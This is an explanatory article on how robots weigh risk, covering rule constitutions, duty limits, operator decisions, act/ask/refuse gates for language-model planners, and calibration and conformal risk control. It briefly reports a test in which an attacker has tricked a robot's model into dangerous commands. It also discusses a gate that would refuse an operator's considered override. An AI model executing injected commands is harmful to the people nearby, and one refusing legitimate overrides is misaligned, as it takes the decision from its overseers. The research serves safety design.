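| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended ten times | 85.7% | 76.9% | 81.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

In normal mode, the best constitution scored only about four percentage points higher than no constitution. Most of its advantage came from adversary mode, where the comparison is not quite fair because the model without a constitution had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable instead of whether it broke a written rule. "Do no harm" alone scored 86.3% in normal mode, which suggests that most of the judgment comes from the model itself, if the model is good. Amending improved the generated rules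 but made the Three Laws worse. The best constitution is also about 300,000 characters long, which is too long for most people to read and slow for a robot to process.

In a separate test on seven driving situations, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already tricked the robot's main model into giving a dangerous command. A second model caught all seven commands with several of the constitutions. It also caught all seven without a constitution when the prompt asked it to think through examples first and reminded it that the situation was real.

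These results come from models released by 2024, and newer ones may score higher. The benchmark tests judgments about everyday instructions, not what a robot does when every option is dangerous and it knows only the probabilities of the outcomes.

### What the constitutions contain about the robot itself

The generated constitutions contain several rules about the robot's own safety, but unlike the Three Laws, they set no fixed order of priority between people and the robot. The list of 32 rules includes one against actions that could damage the robot or objects around it. In a list of 64 rules, one has the robot prioritize its own safety and that of others when it handles hazardous materials, and another puts other people's well-being above the robot's goals. In a list of 24 rules that the model had amended twice, one lets the robot accept a higher risk for the greater good of humanity "or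 for my own existence", and another puts human safety above all else.

If two of these rules conflict, the model has to decide which matters more. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their method can leave conflicts between rules and that a model also needs common sense to apply them. In a live demonstration, their system refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile items. The researchers offer the constitutions for research only and want people to review and edit them for each workplace.

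One rule in the list of 32 has the robot stop all activity and ask for help if it malfunctions. The rule is sensible in a kitchen, but it was not written for rescues and would matter a great deal in one. In the invented rescue, the robot suffers damage but still delivers the air on 20 of every 100 trips through the short corridor. If a damaged robot had to stop before it reached the worker, the corridor would get air to the worker 55 times in 100 instead of 75, and the long way 60 times instead of 65. A planner that put the worker first would then have to switch from the corridor to the long way.

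### Using duties as limits

The main objection to strict rankings is that they handle probability badly. An absolute duty never to risk a person's life rules out everything a robot could do in a mine, because even doing nothing carries some risk. If the robot instead takes whichever route gives the worker the best chance of survival, a difference of a tenth of a percentage point can determine the route, however many more robots are lost. Nobody knows the chance of a roof fall that precisely, so the choice would depend on errors in the estimates.

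One remedy is to treat small differences as ties, but this can go wrong if the planner compares routes in pairs. Suppose three routes offer these chances, and the planner treats any difference of 15 percentage points or less in the chance of reaching the worker as a tie.

| Route | Worker gets air | Robot survives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 75% |
| B | 65% | 95% |
| C | 55% | 99% |

A and B tie on the worker, so the planner ranks B higher because it is safer for the robot. B and C also tie, and C is safer still, so it ranks C above B. But A is 20 points better than C for the worker, so it ranks A above C. Each route loses to another, and the planner could cycle through them forever. Comparing every route with the one that gives the worker the best chance avoids this. That route is A. B is within 15 points of it and C is not, so the planner drops C and chooses B, which is safer for the robot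 than A.

The ranking becomes a limit when the planner sets a minimum for the most important duty, discards every plan below it and optimises among the rest. In the invented rescue, the planner could require a minimum chance of getting air to the worker, then choose the safest route for the robot among those that meet it.

| Required chance of reaching the worker | Choice |
|---|---|
| Above 0, up to 65% | Long way round |
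| Above 65%, up to 75% | Short corridor |
| Above 75% | No route qualifies |

Several of the designs above already combine rules and optimisation in this way. The dutiful vehicle chooses the detour with the highest utility from those that avoid hazard zones and leave time for the assigned rescue. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues trace the idea back to the Ethical Governor, an earlier design by the roboticist Ronald Arkin and others, which vetoes forbidden actions while the robot runs. Sermanet and colleagues propose, but have not built, a separate "safety brain" that would check each instruction against the constitution before it reaches the robot's body.

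Such a minimum is as arbitrary as a limit on losses and has the same sharp cutoff. Unlike a set of equal limits, though, a ranking gives the order in which to drop requirements when no plan can satisfy them all.

In the earlier gas pocket case, separate limits on killing the worker and on losing the robot ruled out both routes, so the robot stayed out. If the owners had ranked the worker's safety above the robot's, the planner would first have relaxed the limit on losing the robot. The robot would then have taken the corridor, with a 25% chance of being lost and a 75% chance of getting air to the worker.

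## Leaving the decision to people

With penalties, limits and rankings, people make the value judgments before the robot sets out, and the robot then applies them. Another view is that a person should also choose what the robot does, using its estimates of how likely each outcome is. In the invented rescue, the operator would see the table's probabilities for each route and choose a route.

### Why a person should decide

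One reason to leave the decision to people is accountability. If the worker dies, the family and the investigators will ask who chose the route and why. An operator can answer them and can be fired for a bad choice. A planner can do neither, and responsibility for its choice may be spread among whoever set the penalty for losing the robot, trained its model of the roof and approved its use. Naming an operator as the decision-maker settles in advance who is responsible, but only if the operator has a real choice, because someone with ten seconds to approve a route they can't check takes the blame for the planner's decision.

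People also know things that are missing from the planner's model. The operator may have heard that a second team will break through from the other side in twenty minutes, which would make staying out a much better option than it appears in the table.

Unusual events are another reason to leave the decision to people, because a robot has little data for its estimates there. Jeremy Pamplin, who runs a DARPA contest for casualty-finding robots, cautioned that the teams still have to check their models on real trauma patients. They trained the models mostly in simulated conditions, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA*, which relays a report by Ars Technica. Zachary Bortoff, who helped write the software for one team's robot dogs, told Tucker (2026), a writer for the University of Maryland, "You can't predict how a robot will respond to weird environments."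 Few people have seen many mine collapses either, so the operator may also judge badly.

### What people decide in the field

Bortoff's team, RoboScout, won the contest's $1.5 million top prize in November 2026 at Disaster City, a training ground in Texas, according to Herschbach's *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage* (2026). Its drones search open ground while robot dogs go into buildings. Their cameras, radar and microphones pick up injuries, heart rate and breathing, and software estimates how urgently each casualty needs help. The casualties appear as coloured pins on the medics' tablets. The medics decide whom to treat or evacuate first, according to Infobae's *Un equipo universitario ganó USD 1,5 millones con perros robot y drones* (2026).

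Tucker describes a rehearsal that summer, with a staged pile-up of 13 vehicles and two dozen casualties. The robots had ten minutes before two medics went in. One medic, James Martin, studied the pins from the sideline, which were red for urgent, yellow for less urgent and black for dead. He sent his partner to patient 22 and took patient 1 himself. Martin made the choice, but he relied on the colours. If the software had wrongly marked a living person black, the medics might have gone elsewhere.

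In the final, RoboScout and its medics found all the volunteers playing casualties, while medics working without robots found about half, Infobae reports. The comparison shows that the robots helped the medics. It can't show how much the medics' judgment added, because that would take a trial in which the robots set the order of treatment alone.

The team's robots can operate autonomously, but its operators also drove them manually for almost 40% of each run, just under the limit for a bonus that rewarded autonomy.

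Dstl, the British government's defence laboratory, tested a similar arrangement in an empty shop, where robots had to find, sample and clean up contamination. The company Createc supplied a drone, a robot dog and four-wheeled vehicles that work autonomously, though an operator can switch them to remote control. Police and bomb technicians keep closer control. *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), a US Department of Homeland Security release carried by Newsroom America, describes a trial in El Paso of Cerberus, a robot dog with an arm. Responders steer it remotely into a dangerous area and watch through its cameras.

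In all these cases, people decide where to send the robots and what to do with the information. But a robot that moves on its own also makes small choices about where to step, and an operator with several robots can't approve each one.

### Acting, asking or refusing

The robot therefore needs a rule for when to hand a decision over. Suppose the robot in the short corridor comes to a cracked stretch of roof. Going on will deliver the air if the roof is sound, but destroy the robot if the roof is failing. The robot estimates a probability p that the roof is sound, and it can go on, turn back, or ask an operator. Assume for now that the operator always gives the right answer.

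We can score each choice by how far it falls short of the best one. With the utilities from the rescue, going on under a failing roof costs 60 points, and turning back under a sound one costs 100, the value of the lost delivery. Asking uses up some of the worker's air and costs 5 points. The average costs are

go on: 60 × (1 − p)

ask: 5

turn back: 100 × p

Going on is cheaper than asking when p is above 1 − 5/60, or about 92%. Turning back is cheaper than asking when p is below 5/100, or 5%. Anywhere between, the robot should ask. In general, if a wrong act costs W, a question Q and a wrong refusal F, the rule is

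act if p > 1 − Q/W

refuse if p < Q/F

ask otherwise

If the robot has nobody to ask, it should continue whenever p is above 37.5%, the break-even figure from the earlier gamble between a clean delivery and a lost robot.

Real operators make mistakes, and the calculation can include them. Suppose p is 60%, so the average loss is 24 for going on and 60 for turning back. If the operator is wrong one time in ten, whatever the state of the roof, the average loss from asking rises from 5 to 5 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 60) = 13.4. Asking is still the best choice. If the operator is wrong more than about 23% of the time, the robot does better by going on without asking.

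### Two gates for instructions

Engineers have mostly applied this rule to instructions for robots that use a language model to plan. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sorts these instructions into four kinds. A clear instruction is possible and permitted, and has one sensible reading. An ambiguous one has several sensible readings. An infeasible one needs an object, place or ability that the robot lacks, and an unsafe one breaks a safety rule or comes from someone not entitled to give it. The paper then assigns a penalty to each response. These penalties express preferences, and an operator can change them.

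| Response | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction costs 2 because a person who insists may lead the robot to carry it out. The gate picks the response with the lowest average cost, which means that it executes only if

P(clear) > 5 × P(ambiguous) + 2 × P(infeasible) + 18 × P(unsafe)

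and refuses only if

4 × P(infeasible) + 5 × P(unsafe) > 3

Each weight in the execution rule is the cost of executing minus the cost of asking, so the weight for unsafe instructions is 20 − 2 = 18. Suppose an instruction is 90% likely to be clear, 6% ambiguous, 1% infeasible and 3% unsafe. The right-hand side of the execution rule is then 0.86, so the robot executes. If one percentage point moves from ambiguous to unsafe, the right-hand side rises to 0.99 and the robot asks. Raising the cost of an unsafe act from 20 to 100 would change the 18 to 98 but not affect the refusal rule, so the robot would ask more often without refusing more often.

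To estimate the probabilities, Derner has the language model classify each instruction ten times and, in a separate answer, rate its ambiguity, infeasibility and risk from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled household instructions combines these ten votes with the ratings. The ratings matter because the votes are often unanimous, which gives little indication of the model's uncertainty. For two of the six model set-ups that Derner tested, a gate based on votes alone never executed a clear instruction.

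Sobczak, Keleşoğlu and Nowak (2026), in *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning*, set their thresholds by hand. A language model reads the instruction alongside a map of the home and gives three scores from 0 to 1: one for ambiguity (a), one for mentions of things that aren't on the map (h), and one for contradictions of the map, such as a refrigerator in the bedroom (c). The overall risk is

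R = 0.30a + 0.40h + 0.30c

The robot first checks hard ceilings on the separate scores. It refuses if h is above 0.80 or c is above 0.85, and it asks if a is above 0.40. It then applies soft thresholds to R, executing if R is at most 0.30, asking if R is between 0.30 and 0.70, and refusing if R is above 0.70.

The ceilings keep low scores from averaging out a high one. If someone sends the robot to a piano that isn't there, h might be 0.9 and the other scores 0. R is then only 0.36, so with the soft thresholds alone the robot would ask a pointless question. The ceiling on h makes it refuse instead. With these settings, every refusal comes from a ceiling, because an instruction that passes all three can score at most 0.30 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 0.695, which is below the soft threshold for refusal.

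Sobczak and colleagues tested the gate on TRUST-NAV, their set of 206 instructions for a robot in a simulated apartment. They report that ordinary language-model planners did well on valid instructions, but the gate was substantially better at spotting ambiguous and contradictory ones. The set covers misunderstandings and includes no physical danger.

Derner compared both gates with simpler methods, using three small language models, each with and without a reasoning step. The tests covered household instructions, two new settings (a factory cell and an indoor delivery robot) and TRUST-NAV. The figures are average penalties per instruction, scored with Derner's table, so lower is better.

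| Method | Household | New settings | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| Acts only if one condition remains plausible | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the costs | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Gate of Sobczak and colleagues | 0.601 | 0.171 | 0.193 |
| Plain prompt | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY did best on household instructions, the kind it was fitted to. Elsewhere its lead over the plain prompt remained large, but the method in the second row, which also used the labelled household instructions, did about as well as CATWAY. The comparison disadvantages Sobczak and colleagues' gate, which had no such data and uses one model answer per decision instead of eleven. Derner also chose CATWAY's candidate designs and the rule for selecting among them after seeing test results, which may make the selected design look better than it is.

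CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the six set-ups. It refused 849 times out of 852 and asked instead in the other three cases. The simpler methods rarely executed them either. The prompt that states the costs did so four times, and the difference between it and CATWAY could be due to chance, so most of CATWAY's advantage comes from avoiding less serious mistakes.

Derner also tested CATWAY with a scripted reply that, after a question, confirmed the instruction and told the robot to go ahead. CATWAY still executed nothing unsafe. That is reassuring in a kitchen, but it means the gate doesn't leave every decision to people. If its safety rules forbade entering under an unstable roof, it would refuse an operator who had weighed the danger and chosen the short corridor. Designers who want people to make the final decision need to specify who can override a refusal.

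Both gates check the wording of an instruction against a written description of the surroundings. Neither estimates the probability that a floor will hold, so a robot in a mine would need that estimate from another source before it could use the same rule.

### When nobody can answer in time

The operator may be slow to answer or out of contact. According to the Homeland Security release, tactical teams may have to work deep inside buildings where radio coverage is unreliable. The rule already covers delay, since a slower answer raises the penalty for asking. In the corridor, the range of probabilities in which the robot should ask shrinks as this penalty rises from 5 points, and disappears at 37.5 points. Above that, the robot should use the 37.5% threshold and decide for itself.

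People can make some of the decisions before they lose contact with a robot. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that a Ukrainian ground robot drove nearly 20 kilometres without human intervention. Soldiers had scanned the route with a laser and built a 3D model of the terrain. The robot then followed the planned route, using cameras and sensors to recognise obstacles. The military unit made this claim about its own mission, and one successful trip is little evidence of how often such trips fail.

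Choosing the route in advance works as long as the ground stays as people scanned it, but a mine roof may collapse after the robot has passed. The operator can set a threshold for the robot to use in such cases when it has no contact, but the operator is then doing the same job as the designers of penalties and limits.

### When there are too many questions

A robot that asks too often tires its operator. CATWAY asked questions about 29% of the household test instructions, though only about 20% were ambiguous, and it executed 72% of the clear ones. The plain prompt asked questions about 23% and executed 92% of the clear ones. At CATWAY's rate, three robots each facing 40 such decisions an hour would send their operator about 35 questions an hour, or one every 100 seconds. An operator under that load may start approving requests without looking. In the corridor, having an operator who is wrong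 more than 23% of the time is worse than having no operator.

The designer can respond by increasing the penalty for asking a question. If the designer doubles Derner's penalties for asking, a robot given an instruction that is either clear or ambiguous will carry it out once the chance that it is clear passes 5/7 (about 71%), instead of 5/6 (about 83%). The penalty could also rise with the number of questions already waiting for the operator. But operators are probably busiest when the situation is most dangerous, so the robot would take the most risks on its own in the most dangerous situations.

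### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping to wait for a person can go wrong, as it did with a delivery robot in Chandler, Arizona, in June 2026. Police were investigating a possible weapons incident on 15 June when Dot, DoorDash's robot, drove into the scene, according to a report by the local outlet 12 News relayed by Geo News (2026). *Meet Dot* (Klebanov, 2025) lists the robot as 5 feet tall and 350 pounds, with a top speed of 20 miles per hour.

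*Food Delivery Robot Caught in the Middle of Arizona SWAT Situation* reports that officers told a delivery robot to turn around, but it continued towards their perimeter. According to La Nación's *¡Salí de ahí! Un robot que hace delivery*, it then stayed where it was while police set off a stun grenade at the window of a house and a man came out with his hands behind his head. DoorDash had no operator there, so police had to contact the company, which sent a technician to take the robot away in a truck.

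DoorDash told The Independent that its robot had "behaved as designed" and had stopped and waited safely, according to Moritz, a legal writer at FindLaw. La Nación reports that DoorDash was still investigating. Stopping may well have been safer than driving on, but the officers wanted the robot to leave, so an emergency stop button would not have helped them.

The three-way rule can account for this if the designer correctly counts the expected loss from waiting. Suppose that a failing roof has an even chance of falling on the robot while it waits for an answer. The expected loss from asking is then 5 + 30 × (1 − p) points, and the robot should ask only when p is between about 27% and 83%, instead of between 5% and 92%. The robot may do better to move to solid ground before asking. If moving is safe and adds 10 points to the loss from asking without danger, it is better than asking on the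 spot whenever p is below two-thirds.

Dot would also have needed a way to take orders from the police. Under CATWAY's definitions, an instruction is unsafe if the person giving it isn't authorized to, so a robot with that gate would refuse an officer's order to leave unless its designers had authorized police to give it.

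## Whether the probabilities can be trusted

Every rule so far treats the probabilities in the rescue table as exact, but somebody has to estimate them, and a small error can change the route. Suppose the chance of damage in the short corridor stays at 20% and q is the chance of losing the robot there, which leaves 0.80 − q for a clean delivery. The corridor's expected value is then

100 × (0.80 − q) + 80 × 0.20 − 60 × q = 96 − 160q

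The long way scores 61, so the corridor is better whenever q is below about 0.22. In the table q is 0.25, so an error of just over three percentage points would change the choice. The other rules leave more room for error.

| Rule | Choice when q is 25% | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value | Long way round | Short corridor if q is below about 22% |
| Worker's chances first | Short corridor | Long way round if q is 35% or more |
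| Loss limit of 10% | Long way round | Short corridor if q is 10% or less |
| Average of the worst tenth | Stay out | Short corridor if q is below about 6% |

Errors close to a threshold lose few points, as an earlier example showed, but large errors lose many. If the planner estimates q at 0.20 and the true value is 0.45, it sends the robot into a corridor worth 24 points when the long way is worth 61.

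Measuring the chance of losing a robot by trial is rarely practical. To estimate a 25% chance of loss to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a team would need about 800 trips and would lose about 200 robots.

### Formulas and trial records

A team that can't afford 800 trips can estimate the danger of each part of a route and combine the parts. Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2020), in *Robot Motion Risk Reasoning Framework*, define a path's risk as the probability that the robot fails to finish it, because it crashes or gets stuck. They use the same product of step-by-step chances as the route planner described earlier, with a separate factor for every danger at every step:

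risk = 1 − product over steps i and dangers k of (1 − r_ik)

Here r_ik is the probability that danger k stops the robot at step i, given that it finished the earlier steps.

In the worked example, a tethered drone flies around an obstacle in twelve steps. At the worst corner, it has a 0.04 chance of failing because the obstacle is close, 0.04 because the turn is sharp and 0.03 because the tether touches the obstacle. Its chance of getting past that step is 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 0.89. Over all twelve steps, its chance of finishing is 0.62, so the path's risk is 0.38.

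The formula treats the dangers at each step as independent of each other. That assumption does little harm here. At the worst corner, the formula gives a risk of 10.6%. The true risk could be as low as 4% if all three failures had the same cause, or as high as 11% if they never happened together.

The input values matter much more. Xiao and colleagues assigned them by hand and left more precise methods to future work. Doubling every value would raise the path's risk to 0.61, and halving every value would lower it to 0.21. Comparisons between routes may be more reliable. In another of their examples, a path through a narrow gap has a risk of 0.14, compared with 0.31 for a roomier path with more turns and a more tangled tether. With a difference that large, the first path can still have the lower risk when the inputs are wrong, provided the errors affect both paths alike.

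Using records of real missions avoids hand-set values, but the records are short and come from other places. The robot at Crandall Canyon failed four times in a row, which would happen one time in 16 even if its chance of failing were only 50%, so that record gives little information about how high the risk was. Carlson's estimate of 6 to 20 hours between failures draws on far more data. If failures come at a steady rate, it implies a 2.5% to 8% chance of failure in a half-hour mission. That range includes the 5% chance of loss on the long way, but it also includes chances above a 5% limit.

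### Learned predictions

Crashes in simulation don't damage real robots, so many teams train a model on simulated trips and use it to predict whether a new trip will succeed. Such a model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the trips it rates at 80%, about 80% should succeed.

Mundane and colleagues checked this for their off-road planner on the 650 simulated drives mentioned earlier, over terrain that was not in the model's training data.

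| Predicted chance of success | Drives | Average prediction | Drives that succeeded | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80% | 61 | 7% | 21% | 13% to 33% |
| 80% to just under 96% | 40 | 92% | 100% | 91% to 100% |
| 96% to just under 100% | 64 | 97% | 100% | 94% to 100% |
| 100% | 485 | 100% | 99.2% | 97.9% to 99.7% |

The model was too pessimistic about paths it expected to fail and slightly too confident about paths it considered certain. The test provides little evidence about intermediate chances. A route like the short corridor, with a 75% chance of success, would belong in the first row. But the average prediction in that row is 7%, so most of its 61 drives had predictions near zero. The row's interval also spans 20 points, far too wide to separate 22% from 25%. Mundane and colleagues also ran the planner on a physical vehicle outdoors, but they give no calibration figures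 for those runs.

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Some of these models attach a probability to each small movement, but that number can be a misleading guide to whether the robot will complete the task. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, give the example of a robot arm moving with nothing in its gripper. If the people who demonstrated the task opened or closed the empty gripper at random, the model will give neither option a high probability, even though the choice doesn't affect success. *CalVLA* (2026) points out that a model can also keep giving its movements high probabilities after the robot has missed its grasp, because copying demonstrations doesn't teach a model whether its attempt will succeed. Both methods therefore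 train on the outcomes of whole attempts.

Calibration alone is not enough for a planner. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues note that a model that always predicts the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, but it gives good and bad attempts the same probability. They use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). The score reflects both calibration and how well the predictions separate successes from failures, and lower is better.

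In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence estimate on a physical robot arm. Their method measures how closely the robot's situation resembles successful demonstrations, then converts that measure into a probability using a small set of runs with known outcomes. For comparison, the last column of the table gives the Brier score of a predictor that always predicts the task's success rate.

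| Task | Successes | Calibration error | Brier score | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup on table | 48 of 50 | 0.10 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
| Duck into cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.05 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
| Fold towel | 24 of 48 | 0.16 | 0.271 | 0.250 |

The method scored slightly worse than the constant guess on all three tasks. The guess had an advantage because it used success rates from the same runs, but a planner that already had each task's success rate would have gained little from the method.

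In simulation, the method was clearly better than the constant guess at telling failures from successes. Huang and colleagues also simulated an expert who took over briefly in the 10% of attempts with the lowest confidence. The success rate rose from 88.7% to 94.7%, compared with 89.7% when the expert took over in a random 9% of attempts. They picked the low-confidence attempts after recording each attempt to its end, which a robot in the middle of a task can't do.

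### A language model's own estimate

A robot that plans with a language model can ask the model how likely it is to succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested such estimates on programming tasks. They offered each model nine contracts in a row, with a reward of $1 for a correct program and a penalty of $1 for a wrong one. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, and one that knew exactly which tasks it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

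Every model overestimated its chances, even after failing repeatedly. The models' decisions were roughly consistent with maximising expected utility given their own estimates, so their poor results came mainly from those overestimates. Some models, including Claude Sonnet 3.5, earned much more once they learned to turn contracts down. In a separate test on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

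Newer models still overestimate their chances of success. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they started computer tasks, to estimate their chance of completing them. The estimates exceeded the true success rate by 13 percentage points for the best-calibrated model on the easier of two test sets, and by 41 points for the worst-calibrated model on the harder one.

Overconfidence favours the dangerous route because losses are more likely there, so a planner can understate them by more. Suppose a planner overstates the chance of a clean delivery on both rescue routes, mostly by understating the chance of loss. If it overstates each by 13 points, the corridor scores 76.8 and the long way 77. At 15 points, the corridor scores 80 and the long way 79, so the planner chooses the corridor.

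Asking a model to explain its reasoning first may not make its stated confidence more reliable. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) varied parts of the written reasoning that a vision-language model produced before stating its confidence. The model's stated confidence in what it saw barely changed in about 64% to 73% of cases, rising to between 70% and 79% after training meant to improve calibration. Derner's CATWAY takes a more cautious approach by fitting a model's answers to instructions that people have labelled.

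### Conformal risk control

Another approach leaves the probabilities unchanged and adjusts how much confidence the planner requires before it acts. Conformal risk control uses past cases to set that threshold so that the average error stays under a chosen limit, even if the predictions are poor.

Suppose a rescue service has 49 past missions and knows which routes turned out to be passable. An error means that the planner would have chosen an impassable one. The service wants errors on at most 10% of missions, so it picks the lowest bar for which

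(errors in past cases + 1) / (number of past cases + 1) ≤ 0.10

| Required chance of success | Errors in 49 missions | Left side of the rule | Missions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 9 | 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.14 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 4 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 0.04 | 17 |

The bar is 0.85. The extra 1 in the rule counts the new mission as an error in advance, because its outcome is still unknown. If the model overstated every probability by five percentage points, the rule would set the bar at 0.90 and the robot would go on the same missions.

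The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that the 50 missions, including the new one, are equally likely to occur in any order. The new mission is then no more likely than any other to be one of the errors. A flooded mine after 49 dry ones breaks this assumption, and the formula does not check for such changes.

The number of past cases also restricts how low the limit can be. With 18 missions and no errors, the left side is 1/19, or 5.3%, so the service could not promise a 5% limit without declining everything. It needs at least 19 missions.

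### Choosing a route after damage

Iqbal and Kumar used conformal risk control on simulated robots whose abilities had changed, which is when old probabilities are least reliable. They took 400 copies of a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, and 400 of a humanoid, the Unitree H1, then weakened up to three joints on each, added weight and made the feet more slippery. For each type of robot, they used 200 copies to train the models, 100 to set the threshold and 100 for testing.

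Each mission offered a direct route over three hazards, a mixed route with one hazard and a detour over six easy stretches. The robot could also decline. A route counted as feasible if the product of its measured success rates was at least 0.7.

Before choosing, a damaged robot made two short trial walks on fairly safe ground, such as a gentle slope. It recorded whether it got across, how fast it went, how much energy it used, how its speed and tilt varied, and how hard each leg's motors worked. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similar past cases, then estimated how the robot would do on the hazards. It based the estimate on how the training robots' trial walks had related to their performance on the hazards.

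Iqbal and Kumar measured how well each method ranked successful hazard crossings above failed ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information about the damaged robot | Ranking score, Go2 | Ranking score, H1 | Falls per robot, Go2 and H1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model from before the damage | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 and 0 |
| Average of other damaged robots | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0 and 0 |
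| Two trial walks | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.05 and 0.07 |
| Four attempts at every hazard | 0.87 | 0.85 | 17.5 and 15.9 |

After a robot was damaged, its own earlier record was a worse guide than the average for other damaged robots. Two trial walks, which caused almost no falls, worked as well as 32 to 36 attempts at the hazards themselves.

The main comparison was between four interfaces, meaning four kinds of information that a learned model can give the planner.

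| Interface | What the planner receives |
|---|---|
| Decision policy | A score for each choice, learned from the choices of an ideal planner that knows the measured outcomes |
| Penalised policy | The same, with a fixed penalty on infeasible routes during training |
| Route-outcome model | A feasibility score and a travel time for each route |
| Capability contract | A chance of success and a travel time for each kind of terrain, which the planner combines along a route |

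The interfaces differ in how the planner can respond to a request for more safety. In an illustration from the paper, the decision policy scores the mixed route at 0.62, the detour at 0.25 and declining at 0.10. The planner goes only if its top route beats declining by a set margin. A wider margin can make it decline but never makes it take the detour, because the mixed route still scores highest. The route-outcome model rates the mixed route at 0.84 and the detour at 0.97. If the planner raises its minimum rating to 0.90, it drops the mixed route and takes the detour.

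The margin for each interface came from the rule in the last section, with 100 calibration robots instead of the 49 missions. Each robot's error rate is the share of its missions on which the planner picks an infeasible route. For a 5% limit, the 100 error rates can total at most 4.05. A planner that switches routes can make more errors under a stricter margin, so Iqbal and Kumar scored each margin by the worst result at that margin or any stricter one.

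The table gives the percentage of missions the robots declined at each error limit. Before any limit applied, all the policies and models matched the ideal planner's choices about equally well, except those with heavy penalties.

| Interface | Go2, 10% | Go2, 5% | Go2, 2% | H1, 10% | H1, 5% | H1, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision policy | 8.7 | 31.8 | 60.7 | 32.4 | 56.6 | 81.8 |
| Best fixed penalty | 6.8 | 8.2 | 16.1 | 24.8 | 40.8 | 71.5 |
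| Route-outcome model | 6.5 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 21.4 | 34.9 | 71.5 |
| Capability contract | 6.9 | 7.7 | 11.7 | 22.3 | 36.4 | 59.9 |

At the 5% limit, predicting outcomes cut declined missions from about 32% to between 7% and 8% on the Go2, and from 57% to about 35% or 36% on the H1. A fixed penalty achieved much of the same reduction, but the best penalty was different at each limit, and the one in the table was picked after the results were known. Iqbal and Kumar didn't test a policy that receives the limit as an input, which might also learn when to switch routes.

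The 5% guarantee covers only the choice of route. It limits how often the planner picks an infeasible route, averaged over all missions offered, with declined missions counted as error-free. On the H1, the error rate with the capability contract was 4.1% of all missions, or about 6.4% of the missions accepted. The limit also holds only on average over possible sets of calibration robots, and with some sets the error rate on the H1 reached 5.7%.

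The guarantee does not limit how often the robot falls. A route with a 70% chance of success counts as feasible, so a planner could follow the rule every time and still choose routes that fail 30% of the time. The feasibility threshold is also a judgment. When Iqbal and Kumar lowered it to 50%, the share of missions declined under the capability contract on the H1 dropped from 36% to 17%.

The guarantee also doesn't cover new kinds of damage. The researchers tested the planners on 80 Go2 robots with worse damage than any in training, such as four or five weak joints. The planners still chose infeasible routes on fewer than 5% of missions, but they declined between 45% and 61% of missions, partly because a safety check makes them decline whenever the trial walks look too unfamiliar. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one robot model and one kind of change.

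All of this happened in simulation, and no robot walked a complete route, because Iqbal and Kumar combined separate recorded crossings. They had only two attempts for each terrain and starting position, so each measured success rate could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

### When conditions change

A guarantee can fail badly when conditions change. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) studies software that estimates a spacecraft's position and orientation from a photograph. The paper uses conformal prediction, a related method that draws a region around each estimate, sized to contain the true answer a chosen share of the time. The researchers set the size using 1,000 synthetic images, and the regions were as reliable as intended on further synthetic images. On real photographs of a mock-up, the regions for orientation contained the truth only 9% to 13% of the time under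 a sun lamp and 21% to 27% under a light box.

*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found the same failure and a partial remedy, which is to make the synthetic images look like real ones before setting the region size. This restored the coverage in most settings, but the regions were wider than necessary, and the paper claims no guarantee. The method also needs real images from the target setting. They don't have to be labeled, but a rescue team is unlikely to have any of a mine after it collapses.

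Ground robots have similar trouble. In *ELLIPSE* (2026), an operator drove a robot over stairs with sharp turns and zigzags, and the system predicted regions that should have contained its true path 90% of the time. The version that set its region size from clean runs had the worst coverage and severely underestimated the errors. Training and calibrating on artificially varied data brought the coverage back up. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026), which includes a demonstration on a small wheeled robot, reports that coverage can drop below its 90% target for a while in unfamiliar conditions. Its planner also trims the regions to leave the robot room to move, which by itself voids the guarantee.

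Even when a robot stays in one place, its past data becomes less representative over time. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behavior as reasons its guarantee doesn't strictly hold in use.

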